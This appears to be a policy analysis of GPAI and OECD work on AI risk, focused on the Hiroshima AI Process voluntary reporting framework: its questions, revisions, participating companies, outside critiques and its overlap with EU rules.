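Some of the ideas are taken up. By November 2025, multilingual and multicultural AI was among the associated projects planned for 2026. Task forces are to turn the proposals from Rio into concept notes for the 2027 programme, which the Plenary will discuss in December, according to the GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Results of the Rio de Janeiro Innovation Workshop* (2026).

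### Incidents, safety and the due diligence guidance

Work on risk has produced the most material, though much of it is the OECD's. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects media reports of harm, or potential harm, from AI, and an OECD paper of 10 February 2026 sorted them into 14 groups. News coverage is a quick way to follow trends, but a rise in reports can reflect growing press interest as well as more harm. Incident reports made to a common standard would be better evidence. In its account of the New Delhi summit, the OECD (2026) says that it and GPAI both promote shared approaches to incident reporting. The OECD had an expert group on incidents before the merger, so GPAI joined work that was already under way.

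The project on the Safety and Assurance of Generative AI, or SAFE, does carry GPAI's name. One part, led by the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, is a map of AI safety technologies and tools, although the United Arab Emirates is not a GPAI member. The OECD scheduled the map's launch for 9 February 2025 and planned to publish it on OECD.AI. Slovakia then put SAFE on the agenda for Bratislava. The OECD's *GPAI expert workshop on AI assurance* (2026) announces a 90-minute session on 8 December 2026, where GPAI's experts will again discuss how to show that an AI system is safe.

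The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published in February 2026, advises companies on how to find and deal with harm that their AI might cause. It should count as an OECD result rather than a GPAI one, because there is no sign that the Plenary approved it. The OECD listed it among its own papers and based it partly on its standards for responsible business conduct, which are separate from GPAI's work. Australia's contact point for those standards, in AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), also attributes it to the OECD alone, and the co-chairs' summary doesn't mention it. Readers could easily credit it to GPAI because it concerns risk, one of the Belgrade topics, it came out at the New Delhi summit in the same week as the Council, and OECD.AI ran an article about it.

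### The rest of the Belgrade list

The table matches the Belgrade topics with work that the OECD or GPAI later announced. The announcements of individual OECD papers don't show whether the Plenary had any input.

| Topic | Work announced since Belgrade | Presented as |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Survey of over 6,000 firms on software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, February 2025 | OECD |
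| Data | Report on access to data and data sharing, February 2025 | OECD |
| Risk | SAFE's map of safety tools, February 2025 | GPAI |
| Risk | Paper on AI incidents and due diligence guidance, February 2026 | OECD |
| Environment | Event on AI's energy and water use, February 2025 | OECD and the engineers' association IEEE |
| Agriculture | Session on food systems, February 2026 | OECD and the Netherlands |
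| Global divide | AI Policy Toolkit, June 2026 | OECD and GPAI |
| Disability | Paper on AI for neurodivergent learners, February 2026 | OECD |
| Intellectual property, biotechnology, gender | None found | – |

The labour and data reports were due within ten weeks of the declaration. A survey of 6,000 firms takes much longer than that, so the OECD must have begun it before ministers met in Belgrade. The reports cover promised topics but did not result from the promise.

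The results on agriculture and the environment are mainly events. Ministers named agriculture as a key project in February 2026, and that June OECD.AI published an article on AI and food security, which is listed in the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability*. Computing power is part of the promised work on infrastructure, though it was not a separate topic in Belgrade. In February 2026 ministers still described live data on computing capacity as a future priority.

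Intellectual property and biotechnology appear neither among the Council's key projects of 2026 nor in the list of AI papers the OECD issued that month. Both lists are selective, so work on these subjects may well exist. But GPAI doesn't publish a table comparing the Belgrade topics with results, so outsiders can't easily tell whether members have dropped a topic or are still working on it.

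## Reporting on the Hiroshima code of conduct

One of the key projects GPAI's ministers named in February 2026 is a public reporting system for organisations that develop or use advanced AI. These organisations describe how they apply a code of conduct that the G7, a forum of seven large, rich democracies, issued in 2023. They had filed 60 reports by late November 2026. But the G7 asked for the system and the OECD built and runs it, so GPAI can claim only a small part of the credit.

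### The code, and who asked for what

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in May 2023, as generative AI was spreading quickly. The code followed on 30 October, the date given in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. It is voluntary, and it asks organisations developing advanced AI to take 11 actions:

1. identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life
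2. look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release
3. publish what their systems can and cannot do
4. share information and report incidents
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk
6. invest in physical security and cybersecurity
7. help users recognise AI-generated content
8. put research into safety and social risks first
9. direct AI towards problems such as climate change and health
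10. support international technical standards
11. protect personal data and intellectual property

At first, nobody had a way to track whether companies followed the code. In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento committed to developing monitoring tools. The G7's digital working group then called on the OECD to design them, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD piloted a questionnaire that summer. It launched the finished reporting framework on 7 February 2025, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

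GPAI became involved later. Its ministers mentioned the Hiroshima Process in their July 2024 declaration, and in the February 2026 summary, which the OECD published, they asked for a framework that was easier to use, wider in scope and open to more participants. Version 2.0 came out three months later and roughly meets those requests, though work on it may have been well under way by February. The framework remained much more closely tied to the G7 than to GPAI. The OECD launched it alongside a G7 ministerial meeting, and G7 ministers welcomed it, as Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities* reports. The G7 countries also promote the Hiroshima Process through their own Friends Group, which includes 57 countries and one region. The framework is best described as an OECD product, made for the G7 and endorsed by GPAI.

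### How an organisation reports

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may report if it is based in an OECD country, a GPAI country or another place that has adhered to the OECD AI Principles. GPAI membership therefore opens the framework to companies in countries such as India. Developers based in China can't take part because China meets none of the three conditions.

The first version had 39 questions, according to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.) Both versions group their questions under the same seven themes, which together cover the 11 actions:

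- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- transparency about AI systems
- governance and incident management
- showing where content comes from
- research and investment in safety
- wider human and global interests

The OECD then publishes the answers in full under the reporting organisation's name, without checking whether they are true. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the Secretariat confirms that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The OECD now states that it does not review, screen, verify or redact reports before publication, and that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

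The only sanction in the pilot rules is removal from the web page that lists participants. An organisation could be removed for reporting late, ignoring a request for more information, giving information it knew to be inaccurate or acting against what it had reported. Since the OECD doesn't check the content of reports, it would probably learn of a false statement only if somebody else exposed it. The annual deadline doesn't look strict either. The pilot rules required a report at least every 12 months, but when the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, it only invited organisations to update their reports annually.

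### One question, two forms

The first question in the original version of the form was how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers it in one sentence, which refers readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's website. Anthropic names no risk category in the answer and does not explain what would make a risk unreasonable. It refers readers to its other publications in 36 of the 39 answers, though it adds some detail in a few of those 36.

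The information may well have been on the website, but a link is a poor substitute for an answer in a public record because the linked page can change. Anthropic filed its report in April 2025, and the answer points to the *Voluntary Commitments* page of its website. That page now mentions SB 53, a California AI law signed in September 2025, so a reader who follows the link today won't see exactly what the company was describing.

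Version 2.0 splits the question in two. In the blank form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, an organisation first ticks all the statements that apply:

- it keeps its own classification of risks
- it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, beyond which extra safeguards apply
- it follows an outside framework, which it must name
- it consults outside groups about its risk categories
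- it does something else, which it must describe

Reporting organisations must then explain in writing how they decide when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable". Those without formal thresholds can describe their decision process instead.

This is an improvement. Companies that only list risk categories now give different answers from those that also set capability thresholds, and researchers can count each group. The term "unreasonable" now has its own question, whereas before it appeared in an example that companies could ignore. But a ticked box doesn't show how good a classification is or whether staff use it, and a company could still put only a link in the text box.

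The new form is also less simple than the OECD's publicity suggests. The theme on identifying risks had eight questions in the first version. It now has six numbered questions and ten follow-ups, though organisations can skip some of these. In its guidance from the pilot, the OECD estimated that the whole form would take three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation can gather the information.

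Companies that report also helped redesign the form. Microsoft has described its work in an OECD-led informal task force that developed version 2.0, according to IT Brief Australia. This probably made the form more practical, but some of the options somewhat favor developers. As a safeguard for the lawful use of training data, a company can select that its training is a "non-consumptive use" or that it prepares data in a "transformative" way. Both phrases resemble arguments that AI companies use to defend training on copyrighted works, and neither describes much of a safeguard for authors.

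### Who has reported

Nineteen organisations had reported by late April 2025, and 25 had by the end of the year. Nine were Japanese and seven American. No further reports appeared until version 2.0 opened on 28 May 2026. Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September, and the OECD published all of them on 2 October. Four more followed in November.

Sixteen of the 31 organisations had almost certainly reported in 2025 too, and 15 were new. The biggest change was in France, which had no reports in 2025 and nine in the new round, more than any other country. France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch, which suggests that government encouragement can lead more organisations to report. Most of the French newcomers do not develop leading models. They include RATP, the Paris transport operator, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers.

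The record of the better-known model developers is uneven:

| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026, by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | None listed, though it had pledged to |
| AI21 | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No, though it had pledged to |
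| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

The best reason to consider the framework important is that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft participate. Meta and xAI, which both develop large models, are the most important companies that could report but have not. The framework gives them no incentive to take part except reputation.

More than 50 organisations pledged at the launch to complete a report using version 2.0, but only about 20 had done so by late November. SoftBank and Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI developer, both made the pledge but had not reported since April 2025. Organisations that have not yet reported can still be included in the OECD's next full analysis if they do so by 15 January 2027. The original deadline was 1 September 2026.

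### What the OECD found in the reports

The OECD published its first analysis in September 2025, summarising the practices in 20 reports by theme. According to the OECD (2025), many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. These included adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and AI tools that help people understand how a model behaves. Larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for risks to society as a whole.

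These findings are based on what organisations wrote about themselves, so they cannot show whether large firms manage risk better or simply have more staff to write about it. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (2025), Frank Hersey of the news service MLex highlighted the wide variation between reports and attributed it partly to the unstructured form. Hersey also noted the influence of EU law on how the companies govern AI. The OECD article that accompanied the analysis, *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, promised "unprecedented insight into the inner workings of the AI industry". That is hard to reconcile with a report like Anthropic's, which mostly points to pages the company had already published.

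The tick-boxes in the new round make it possible to count how many organisations reported a practice and then use the written answers to see how it worked. Sara Rendtorff-Smith, Eunseo Dana Choi and Lucia Russo used this new method in *Inside AI risk management*, published by the OECD on 23 November 2026, to review the 31 reports submitted from June to September. The paper is the first in a series and gives their opinions rather than the OECD's official view.

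The second article, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, followed on 1 December. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific ways of identifying the risks agents pose, and 16 described how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's life. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other software it connects to. One of the eight was a business with fewer than ten employees, so this kind of assessment isn't limited to large firms.

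The figure of eight is probably the most useful of these results. An agent's ability to do harm depends heavily on what it can access, so an assessment of the model alone will miss a lot. The figure may be too low, because an organisation could do the assessments counted here without mentioning them. The sample is small and made up of volunteers, who are likely to be more interested in AI governance than most companies, so the numbers are not a reliable estimate for the industry.

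### The Brookings study and version 2.0

Bogen and colleagues, several of whom work for the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, carried out the most thorough outside study so far. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published it in January 2026. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses from people working on AI, and interviewed designers of the framework, civil society groups, and large developers and users of AI. Unlike the OECD, they also sought out people who knew little about the framework and organisations that had chosen not to report. Researchers were the largest group of respondents, so the survey is weaker evidence of what business customers want.

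Participants valued the framework and wanted to improve it. They thought the process could help companies find gaps in their governance, settle who is responsible for what and show customers how they handle risk. The flexible form let very different organisations take part, from large developers to firms with fewer than ten staff.

That flexibility made the reports hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the others took mixed or other approaches. TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable, and Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy, described the advice it gives clients.

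Bogen and colleagues also found that some developers of large models, which had the most to disclose, gave surprisingly little detail. They relied on their own policy documents and were vague about how these worked in practice, while smaller organisations tended to answer more directly. Most reports did not clearly separate what an organisation already did from what it planned to do. Companies described safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates.

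Companies also did not know whether to write for regulators, business customers or the public, who need different information. About half of the survey's respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Even organisations that had helped to develop it were reluctant to use it, and fewer than half of the 17 in the original task force submitted a report.

Version 2.0 deals well with the problems of format and hardly at all with those of proof:

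| Criticism | What version 2.0 does | How far this answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are hard to compare | Adds fixed options to many questions and keeps space for explanation | Mostly |
| Developers and deployers answer the same questions | Asks for the organisation's role and marks the questions meant for it | Mostly |
| The audience is unclear | Helps organisations choose questions, but does little to define who should read the answers | Little |
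| Plans and current practice are mixed | Separates them in a few places, such as the question on controls for AI agents | Little |
| Reports contain few measurements | Asks which metrics an organisation uses, without generally requiring the results | Little |
| Nobody verifies the answers | Asks about independent testing, but relies on the organisation's word | Hardly at all |

Bogen and colleagues wanted readers to be able to filter reports by company size and by whether the organisation is a developer or a deployer. Version 2.0 of the form collects an organisation's role and, optionally, its size, but readers still can't search the website by either. They can search by keyword, country and reporting period.

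The remaining weakness partly reflects what companies will accept. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the organisations that had reported, and met objections to their proposal to rank or score the reports. A company with weak practices has reason to prefer reports that nobody can compare. Participation is voluntary, so some companies would probably leave if the OECD started auditing answers. But without any checking, a careful company gets little more credit than one that merely writes well. Salesforce, which reported in both rounds, promotes the framework in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, but that advantage is worth much less if customers cannot tell whether a report is accurate.

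There are ways to put more pressure on companies without making the OECD a regulator. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies disclose which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who the auditor was and what they found, and that governments consider reports when they buy AI systems or fund projects. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada can advance international AI governance at the G7* goes further and proposes that governments require reporting by law or as a condition of contracts and funding. It also objects that an organisation can complete the questionnaire with incorrect information. Compulsory reporting would bring in companies such as Meta and xAI, but it would not prevent incorrect answers unless somebody also checked them.

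### The overlap with EU rules

Companies that sell AI in the EU already have to document much of what the framework asks about. The EU's AI Act is binding, and developers of general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with it. In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared each question in version 2.0 with both texts. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, gives the results.

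CeSIA found that 80% of the questions refer to matters the EU regime covers. Of those, 58% align strongly or partly with its requirements, which is about 46% of all the questions. Another 34% or so refer to matters the regime covers but align less closely with its requirements, and the remaining 20% fall outside it. Each question counts equally in these figures, and deciding what qualifies as partial alignment takes some judgement.

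The overlap makes a Hiroshima report less work for a company that already complies with EU law, because it can reuse evidence it has already gathered. The public also benefits because Hiroshima reports are published in full, while much of the evidence for EU compliance goes only to regulators. Filing a Hiroshima report helps less with EU compliance. The OECD states that taking part in the framework does not amount to compliance with any other, so the company still has to satisfy the EU separately.
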